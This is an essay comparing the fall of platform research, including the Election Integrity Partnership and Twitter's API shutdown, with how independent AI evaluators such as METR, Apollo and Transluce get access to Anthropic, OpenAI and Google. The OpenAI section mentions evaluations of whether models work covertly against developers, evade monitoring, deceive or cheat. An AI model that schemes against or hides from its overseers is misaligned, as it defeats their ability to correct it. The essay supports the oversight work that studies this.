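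New funding could pay for researchers again, but it can't recover data that nobody collected or shared at the time. AI evaluators could lose a lot in a gap of similar length. METR lists eight rounds of work on new OpenAI models between August 2024 and June 2026, roughly the period between the news of Stanford's retreat and the renewed interest.

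## The view that researchers' own conduct cost them trust

Some critics think platform research deserved to lose its standing. They say researchers not only studied social media but also judged which political posts were false and reported them to the platforms, while in contact with federal agencies. If these critics are right, the retreat was partly a correction, and AI evaluators can avoid a similar retreat by behaving differently.

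### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

Most of the dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, the 2020 election project that DiResta helped run. Four organizations formed it about 100 days before the vote: the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. They looked for false or misleading claims about the voting process, such as a wrong election date or an unsupported story about discarded ballots. They did not cover general claims about the candidates.

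Each case became a "ticket" in shared tracking software. The partnership's own analysts, many of them students, filed most of the tickets. Outside groups could also file tickets, including the NAACP, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and a nonprofit clearinghouse that passed on reports from state and local election officials. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, helped fund the clearinghouse.

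One analyst checked that the claim was in scope and saved the evidence. Another traced where the claim had started and how it was spreading. A manager then decided whether to tell anyone outside, such as a platform or an election official who could correct the claim in public.

The partnership's final report, from March 2021, counted 639 tickets in scope. Analysts brought in at least one outside organization on 363 of them. Platforms acted on about 35% of the links they received, mostly by adding a label, and removed about 13%.

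Contact with the government began before the launch. The idea came from Stanford students who had interned at CISA and noticed that election officials had nobody to analyze online rumors for them. The researchers discussed the plan with the agency and kept talking to it during the campaign. CISA was also forwarding election officials' complaints directly to platforms, so a platform could hear about the same post from both the agency and the researchers.

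### The charge of censorship by proxy

Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made the case against the partnership in November 2023, after obtaining the tickets by subpoena. The First Amendment bars officials from suppressing lawful speech. The staff argued that officials had evaded this limit by letting universities make the requests for them. They published tickets in which researchers recommended that platforms label or remove posts, including some that the staff considered jokes, opinions or true statements. They also published a July 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council employee wrote that the group had set up the partnership at CISA's request. The researchers denied this and said the idea and the decisions were their own.

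Jankowicz gives a fuller reply in *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz, CEO, The American Sunlight Project (DIS0054)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee in December 2025. She has a stake in the dispute because she briefly led a federal disinformation board that critics also accused of censorship. She first points out that some of the Twitter Files writers claimed the partnership had "censored" 22 million tweets, when that was the number it tracked. It identified 2,890 as likely violations of Twitter's rules, about 0.013% of the total, and Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those.

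These numbers refute the claim about 22 million tweets, but they don't resolve the committee's main complaint. Twitter still acted on roughly 1,000 posts, and a few widely shared posts can matter more than millions that few people read. The refusals show that researchers could not order a removal, but not how many of the 1,000 posts Twitter would have acted on without a ticket.

Jankowicz's second point is that researchers have their own First Amendment right to study public posts and to tell anyone what they find, including platforms and the government, and that platforms, as private businesses, may enforce their own rules. This is a good defense for researchers who act on their own judgment. It would be weaker if officials had chosen the posts and used the researchers to pass them on, which is why the two sides argue so much about who started the partnership.

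They also disagree about bias. The committee's staff saw a project aimed mainly at conservatives. In reply, Jankowicz cites several studies, including one on how differences in what people share can lead to unequal penalties. If one party's supporters share more misinformation, even neutral rules will affect them more. But critics who distrust the people deciding what counts as misinformation have little reason to accept that explanation.

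### What *Murthy v. Missouri* settled

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users made a broader version of the charge in court, arguing that the White House, CISA, the FBI and health agencies had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana largely agreed and restricted officials' contacts with platforms. The judge also barred officials from working with the partnership and the Stanford observatory to suppress lawful posts. An appeals court removed the ban on working with the two groups, partly because the researchers were not defendants and might have free speech rights themselves.

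In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It therefore did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something a federal defendant did.

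Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that they had not shown this. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, often used their own judgment, and had begun to restrict some of the content before the officials contacted them. A plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction to a particular official's actions, and general evidence of government pressure was not enough. Barrett added that several of the lower court's factual findings appeared clearly wrong.

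The Court did not decide whether the officials' conduct amounted to coercion rather than persuasion. A month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, the justices had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Murthy* with two colleagues, thought that the White House had probably coerced Facebook and that one plaintiff had shown enough to sue.

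The case went back to Louisiana, and in January 2025 an administration that agreed with the plaintiffs took over the defense. The two sides settled in 2026 through a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that limits how some federal agencies may pressure platforms over posts. The settlement reflects the change of government more than what happened in 2020.

*Murthy* was therefore not a ruling on the partnership. But Barrett's reasoning about causation weakens the case for blaming the researchers for a removal. If a platform's own judgment makes it hard to trace a decision to the White House, it is at least as hard to trace one to a university's ticket.

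### The parallel charge against AI evaluators

Critics of AI evaluators mostly complain about independence, not censorship. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht warned that opponents of AI regulation would use evaluators' connections against them. Many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want to write evaluations into law, so those groups are in effect campaigning for work that would go to their sister organizations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it probably reduced political support for the bill in the meantime.

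The attack he expected came in September 2026. Its main target was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good. Many of its followers consider advanced AI a threat to humanity, and some have joined the leading AI companies for that reason. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called organizations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics of platform research had already popularized a similar phrase, the "censorship industrial complex".

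Semafor also described an administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, in Gold (2026), *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. The movement is an easy partisan target, since 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey cited by Fortune in Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Fortune article presents the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The attacks may not be working, because a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

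Effective altruism does have ties to the AI industry. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder linked to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. A connection to the movement is a reason to check an evaluator's methods, but it doesn't show that a particular test was wrong.

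More specific complaints followed within days. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

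The table sets some of the ties beside METR's public answers.

| Tie | What critics point to | METR's rule or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company support | Free use of AI models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars | It takes no money from AI companies and discloses the free use |
| Donors | $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded; Coefficient's main donors invest in Anthropic | It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies |
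| Staff | An Anthropic employee left to join METR, as Curi reports | It reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Family | A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Christiano joined after the investigation had ended |
| Social life | Some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and METR shares a research center with some of them | It disclosed both facts itself |

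Some of these ties are more troubling than others. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof. METR has many other donors, and its *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026, so it could probably survive without a grant of that size.

The social ties are harder to dismiss. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges points to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient, under its old name, had funded. Most people would want to know this history before relying on METR as Anthropic's main outside check, though it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic can influence METR's findings.

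### How METR and others handle conflicts

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a practical test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment, then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading all of it. The test rightly covers how a conflict looks as well as whether it changed the result. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction.

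METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the group was open to gifts from individual AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's rule now excludes gifts from all employees of frontier AI companies.

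Other evaluators set different limits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows such gifts but requires Transluce to publish the totals. In 2025, unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in more established industries. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company. A strict reader could object to any of these arrangements, since free model use, employee donations and fees all give an evaluator something to lose.

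METR has also tried to correct exaggerated ideas of its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access. Gyges accuses METR of not making a similar correction after Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. The complaint has some merit, because the comparison relies on the credibility of officials who have legal powers that METR lacks.

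The field's common standard has larger gaps than METR's own policy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, publishes minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who also work for the company under study or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that this misses people who recently left the company, finished consulting for it or have a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

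Bak-Coleman found several cases where this mattered. One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures of this, which the checklist didn't require. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report doesn't show his recent job at OpenAI.

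Ties to a competitor can also matter. OpenAI chose Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let experts with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

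### Critics who expect opposite errors

The administration and the independence critics distrust evaluators for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks and his allies think the evaluators' movement exaggerates the danger of AI, so they would expect findings that are too alarming. Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry about friendships, future jobs and continued access, which would make findings too kind to the company.

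As a result, one group will see an evaluator's alarming reports as ideological, and the other will see its reassuring reports as bought. Platform researchers mainly faced accusations of bias in one direction, but an evaluator can't satisfy both sets of critics by adjusting its tone. Making its tests easier for others to repeat would help with both complaints, though only to the extent that AI companies allow it.

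### Would separating the roles have protected researchers?

Leicht concludes from these conflicts that the people who run evaluations should be separate from the people who campaign to make them compulsory. The partnership's history suggests also separating research from enforcement, so that whoever measures a problem doesn't also ask a company to act against particular users.

If researchers had only published their findings, there would have been no private requests for Congress to release, and the committee would have lacked some of its best evidence. But the researchers would also have been less useful, because a false rumor about polling hours can do its damage in a day. They could have acted just as quickly, with less secrecy, by posting each warning publicly as they sent it.

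Keeping research separate from reporting posts would not have preserved the researchers' access to data. The New York University researchers were studying political ads when Facebook disabled their accounts. Twitter and Meta later closed their research tools to everyone, including academics who had never reported a post.

It might not have protected their reputation either. Jankowicz's Disinformation Governance Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had no operational authority, no budget and no full-time staff besides her. Critics were calling it a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its public launch in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because the board belonged to the government and, as Jankowicz admits, was badly named. But it suggests that having no power to remove posts is a weak defense once opponents have decided what a group is for.

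AI evaluators have only partly separated these roles. METR doesn't decide whether a company releases a model. But it says it developed an early version of the approach behind many companies' safety policies, and it has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office. Embedded evaluators would move closer to enforcement, because Amodei's proposal, which Gyges quotes, would have them report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

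Leicht suggests leaving the testing to less mission-driven, for-profit companies, which government institutes and civil society groups would hire and direct. That would reduce the political conflict, and it would work best if the AI companies did not choose or pay the testers.

Leicht's essay also shows how too much separation could do harm. When companies release models despite alarming test results and nothing bad happens, everyone learns to ignore the tests. He therefore wants evaluations to lead to clear advice, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. An evaluator that gave such advice would be in a similar position to a researcher who recommends removing a post, so Leicht suggests that someone else could turn the results into a recommendation.

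### Would disclosure have protected them?

The partnership had disclosed a lot in its 2021 report, which named its partners, described its contacts with government and explained how the tickets worked. Its critics then used the report, including its figure of 22 million tweets, against the partnership.

It had not published the tickets themselves, though. If it had published them soon after the election, with private details removed, people whose posts it had flagged could have challenged its judgments, and the committee could not have presented the tickets as a discovery three years later. Publishing them might have persuaded readers who had not yet taken a side. It probably wouldn't have satisfied the committee, and it wouldn't have kept Twitter's API open.

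METR's candor has had a similar effect. Gyges praises it, then uses METR's statement about social ties as evidence against METR. Secrecy would still be riskier, because the job talks with Anthropic would have hurt METR more if a reporter had uncovered them than they did when METR disclosed them.

Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has the same reason to be lenient after telling readers about it. METR would have to take the person off the assessment or require a waiting period before they could join the company. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. METR has only about 35 employees, so it might struggle to staff an assessment without anyone who has recently worked at a leading lab, has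 applied to one or has a spouse who works at one.

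## Whether the company under study can end the access

Even researchers with no conflicts of interest or political enemies need data, and the platforms decided who got it. Platforms could take it away by closing a tool, but Facebook also supplied faulty data and shut individual researchers' accounts, and Twitter raised its prices beyond what most academics could pay. AI companies have put more in writing about what evaluators may see and publish, but they still control most access.

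### What platform researchers lost

Social Science One, the program with the half-empty dataset, began in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily designed it so that academics would apply to an independent body for Facebook's data, and Facebook would have no right to approve their findings. The main dataset took almost two years to arrive. It covered about 38 million links that users had shared publicly, with counts of how many people had seen, clicked and shared each one. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done.

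In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with the data Facebook had given researchers and found that the numbers didn't match. In September the New York Times reported that the researchers' data left out Americans whose political leaning Facebook could not infer, about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for a year and a half. Because the missing people were the least politically engaged, studies based on the data had probably overstated how many Americans saw political falsehoods. Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had released a second set of figures.

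The New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, tried to avoid this dependence. Facebook's public ad archive did not show how advertisers had targeted political ads, so their browser extension, Ad Observer, also recorded Facebook's explanation of why each volunteer had seen an ad. About 6,500 people had installed it by October 2020, when Facebook demanded that the project stop. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, and they also lost access to CrowdTangle and the ad archive's API. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project lost access too.

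Facebook said it had to act because of a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later a senior FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook could not switch off the extension itself because it ran in the volunteers' browsers.

Twitter's decision affected far more people. On February 2, 2023, it announced that free API access would end in a week, though it missed that deadline. Approved academics had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free. Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, and even the $5,000 tier covered only a tenth of the old academic allowance. Wired reported that packages for large customers started at $42,000 a month.

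The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers later that year. According to Reuters, they reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The survey reached only some of the data's users, so the real losses were probably larger. Some researchers also risked losing what they had already collected. In May 2023 the British newspaper *i* reported that Twitter had told academics with contracts for a 10% sample of all tweets to pay the new price or delete their data. The same month, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive from which researchers had downloaded years of posts.

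Journalists used CrowdTangle to show that right-wing commentators often had the most popular link posts on Facebook, which annoyed some executives. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in early 2022. In March 2024, Meta announced that it would close the tool that August, less than three months before the US presidential election.

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, was better in some ways, since it included comments and view counts, which CrowdTangle had lacked. But researchers had to apply through the University of Michigan and do most of their analysis inside a controlled environment, with tight limits on what they could download. Most commercial newsrooms did not qualify. Election officials and local reporters who had used a CrowdTangle dashboard to watch rumors spread therefore had no equivalent tool.

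### Independence by permission

Meta's studies of the 2020 election gave outsiders the deepest access of the period. Seventeen academics worked with Meta's staff on experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics registered their plans in advance and had final control over the content of the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses.

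Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In the journal *Science* in July 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that it should not be a model for later partnerships. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission." Meta did not dictate the findings, but the academics could ask only for data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far better what existed. The project also took place only because Meta decided it would.

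A later dispute concerned an experiment in which some users saw posts in chronological order for three months, with no measurable change in their political attitudes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed during the experiment, and that views of news from untrustworthy sources had fallen by about a quarter. The chronological feed had therefore been compared with a normal feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. The comparison could still be accurate for those weeks, but it was weaker evidence of how the feed usually affected people.

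### METR inside Anthropic

AI evaluators' current arrangements resemble the election studies more than the old Twitter API. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with Accenture and SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* that the team's tools are roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

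METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

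The October terms protect publication better than a company's goodwill would, because a reader can learn that METR objected to a redaction. They do less to protect METR's access, and they don't answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can end it. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices cannot continue its work if the company takes the laptops back.

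METR has a useful practice for reviewing reports that a company might later try to improve. When it criticized Anthropic's February risk report, METR published its review of the report as first received alongside a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original. Anthropic could fix its argument, but its original errors stayed on record, such as counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

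### What readers could not see in November

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first large test of these publication rights. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

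METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms announced in October limited redactions to a few kinds. The project had started two months before Anthropic announced those narrower categories, which may explain the difference. METR could say whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

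METR still published a disagreement with Anthropic the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers learned of this disagreement even though much of the related evidence stayed private.

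The British Parliament has since tried to see that evidence. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White repeated that the evidence could help other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). He argued that Anthropic could keep the evidence from competitors without keeping it from Parliament.

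Byrne's distinction is sensible. If the only danger is that a rival will copy Anthropic's methods, a small group bound by confidentiality could check the evidence without much risk. Parliamentary committees sometimes leak, and Anthropic may not want to set a precedent for every legislature that asks. But METR's main conclusion now rests partly on evidence that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine, and a second evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the work.

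### Declining a test, or weakening one

When testing is voluntary, a company can submit most of its models to an evaluator and withhold one when it prefers to. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In a written answer on December 3, a minister said the AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both reports can be true if Anthropic withheld that model but submitted others.

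Access can also get worse without the user knowing. In June 2026 researchers found a passage in Anthropic's system card saying that Claude Fable and Mythos would detect requests about building frontier language models and limit their effectiveness on them without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read AI blog, linked to a Wired report that Anthropic had apologized after an outcry and would make the limits visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

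Anthropic had at least disclosed the policy, and its purpose was to hinder people building competing models. But an outside tester who ran such tasks through an ordinary account could have mistaken the hidden limit for the model's real ability. This resembles the Social Science One error, except that Anthropic imposed the limit deliberately. An embedded evaluator who can see the company's internal settings is in a much better position to notice such a limit.

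### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI announced the first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

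Each group has a different job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans in detail:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It starts with whether training rewarded such behavior.
- **Goodfire** will analyze the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.
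- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce** will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

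Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good groups and deserves credit for taking a voluntary step. But he says the step doesn't meet Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce has published the most complete access terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training runs. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment but uses OpenAI's computing power, and it describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

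OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to the same committee.

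The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce finds such a problem in an unreleased model, the board committee will learn about it but the public will not. Transluce can appeal to the committee, which ranks above the managers it is dealing with but is still part of the same organization.

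Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

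Under a separate rule for conversations, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule can stop an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward but true statement out of a report when no document supports it.

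Outside researchers focused on how little informal contact the assessors would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

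### The three dismissals at OpenAI

These rules came a few weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company announced the dismissals on October 9. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

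The researchers dispute this and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak told the Associated Press that the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

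Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time. Greenblatt was also one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a communication rule without leaking any secrets, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly because it disliked the conversations. Disappearing messages make this hard to settle because they may have removed the evidence that would show whether the researchers were at fault. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to tell them by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone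 else for talking to safety groups.

The firings can make employees more cautious even if they don't know who is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence against letting companies supervise themselves. When employees are more cautious, evaluators learn less from interviews, and staff often know which test was rushed or which warning a manager ignored before any document records it.

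OpenAI's system of approved contacts could help with this. An employee on the list knows that they can talk to Apollo, whereas the three researchers only thought they were allowed to talk to METR. But someone with a complaint about a manager may not be on the list, and Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it can hear the details. Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR as with a colleague is more encouraging on paper. But staff at either company can't be sure how it would treat them if a conversation led to a damaging report.

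### A test the company cannot read

AVERI's August pilot with Google dealt with a different kind of dependence. An evaluator that tests a model through an API normally sends its questions to the company in readable form. The company could train a later model on them, after which a good score would show only that the model had seen the test. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies almost never share the weights.

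MINT Research explains how the pilot protected both sides. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The process went roughly like this:

1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that the enclave would run and on who would receive the result.
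2. The hardware produced a signed record of the code it had loaded, so that neither side could swap in something else.
3. Google supplied the encrypted weights and AVERI the encrypted questions.
4. Once both had approved, the enclave ran the test. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

The difficult part was that both sides had code they wanted to keep secret. The designers broke it into small pieces and let the hidden pieces use only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then accept code it couldn't read, because that code had no way to carry the questions out. (Google's code turned out to be too complicated to handle entirely like this, which is one reason the separation was incomplete.)

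Encryption added less than 5% computing overhead, according to Nvidia's measurements of the chip. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions. The pilot went well beyond a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic, which used only GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five sample questions. But the pilot fit on one chip, and the largest models need many chips working together.

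Hiding testers' questions from the company would have helped with some of what went wrong on the platforms, because the company couldn't prepare for the test or suspend a tester for asking about an embarrassing subject. But Google had to approve the run before it could begin, and it can refuse the next one. The method also tests only a finished model's answers, so it couldn't replace METR's interviews or Apollo's study of training.

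### The arrangements compared

The table compares the arrangements using the same questions. The company could end the access on its own in every case, so the second column shows what the outsider would still have if it did.

| Arrangement | If the company withdraws | Who sees findings first | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Data already shared, with its errors | Researchers | Researchers |
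| NYU Ad Observatory | The browser extension and its volunteers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Twitter's free API | Saved tweets, though Twitter told some users to delete theirs | Researchers | Researchers, with limits on sharing tweets |
| CrowdTangle | The narrower Meta Content Library, for those who qualify | Users | Users |
| 2020 election studies | Papers already under way, if Meta's staff finish the analysis | Meta's staff and the academics together | Academics; Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds |
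| METR at Anthropic | Published reports and what the staff remember | METR, then Anthropic to check for redactions | METR; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Its right to explain the limits of its work | Apollo, then OpenAI | Apollo; OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm some staff statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A route to the board committee | Transluce, then OpenAI | Transluce, except for results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
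| METR at OpenAI | Earlier public work on OpenAI's models | METR, then OpenAI | METR, after a period for OpenAI to respond |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Its own analysis tools | OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes part of what it learns |
| AVERI and Google | Its unused questions, still secret | AVERI, then Google | The public got the method but no score |

AI evaluators can learn more about the companies they study than most platform researchers can. At least one evaluator has spent several weeks working inside a company with access to its internal records, which Twitter never gave an outside academic. Some evaluators also have a written right to say that a company removed evidence, which would have helped researchers who used Social Science One's data. METR works with several competing companies, so it could keep studying the field if one of them ended its access.

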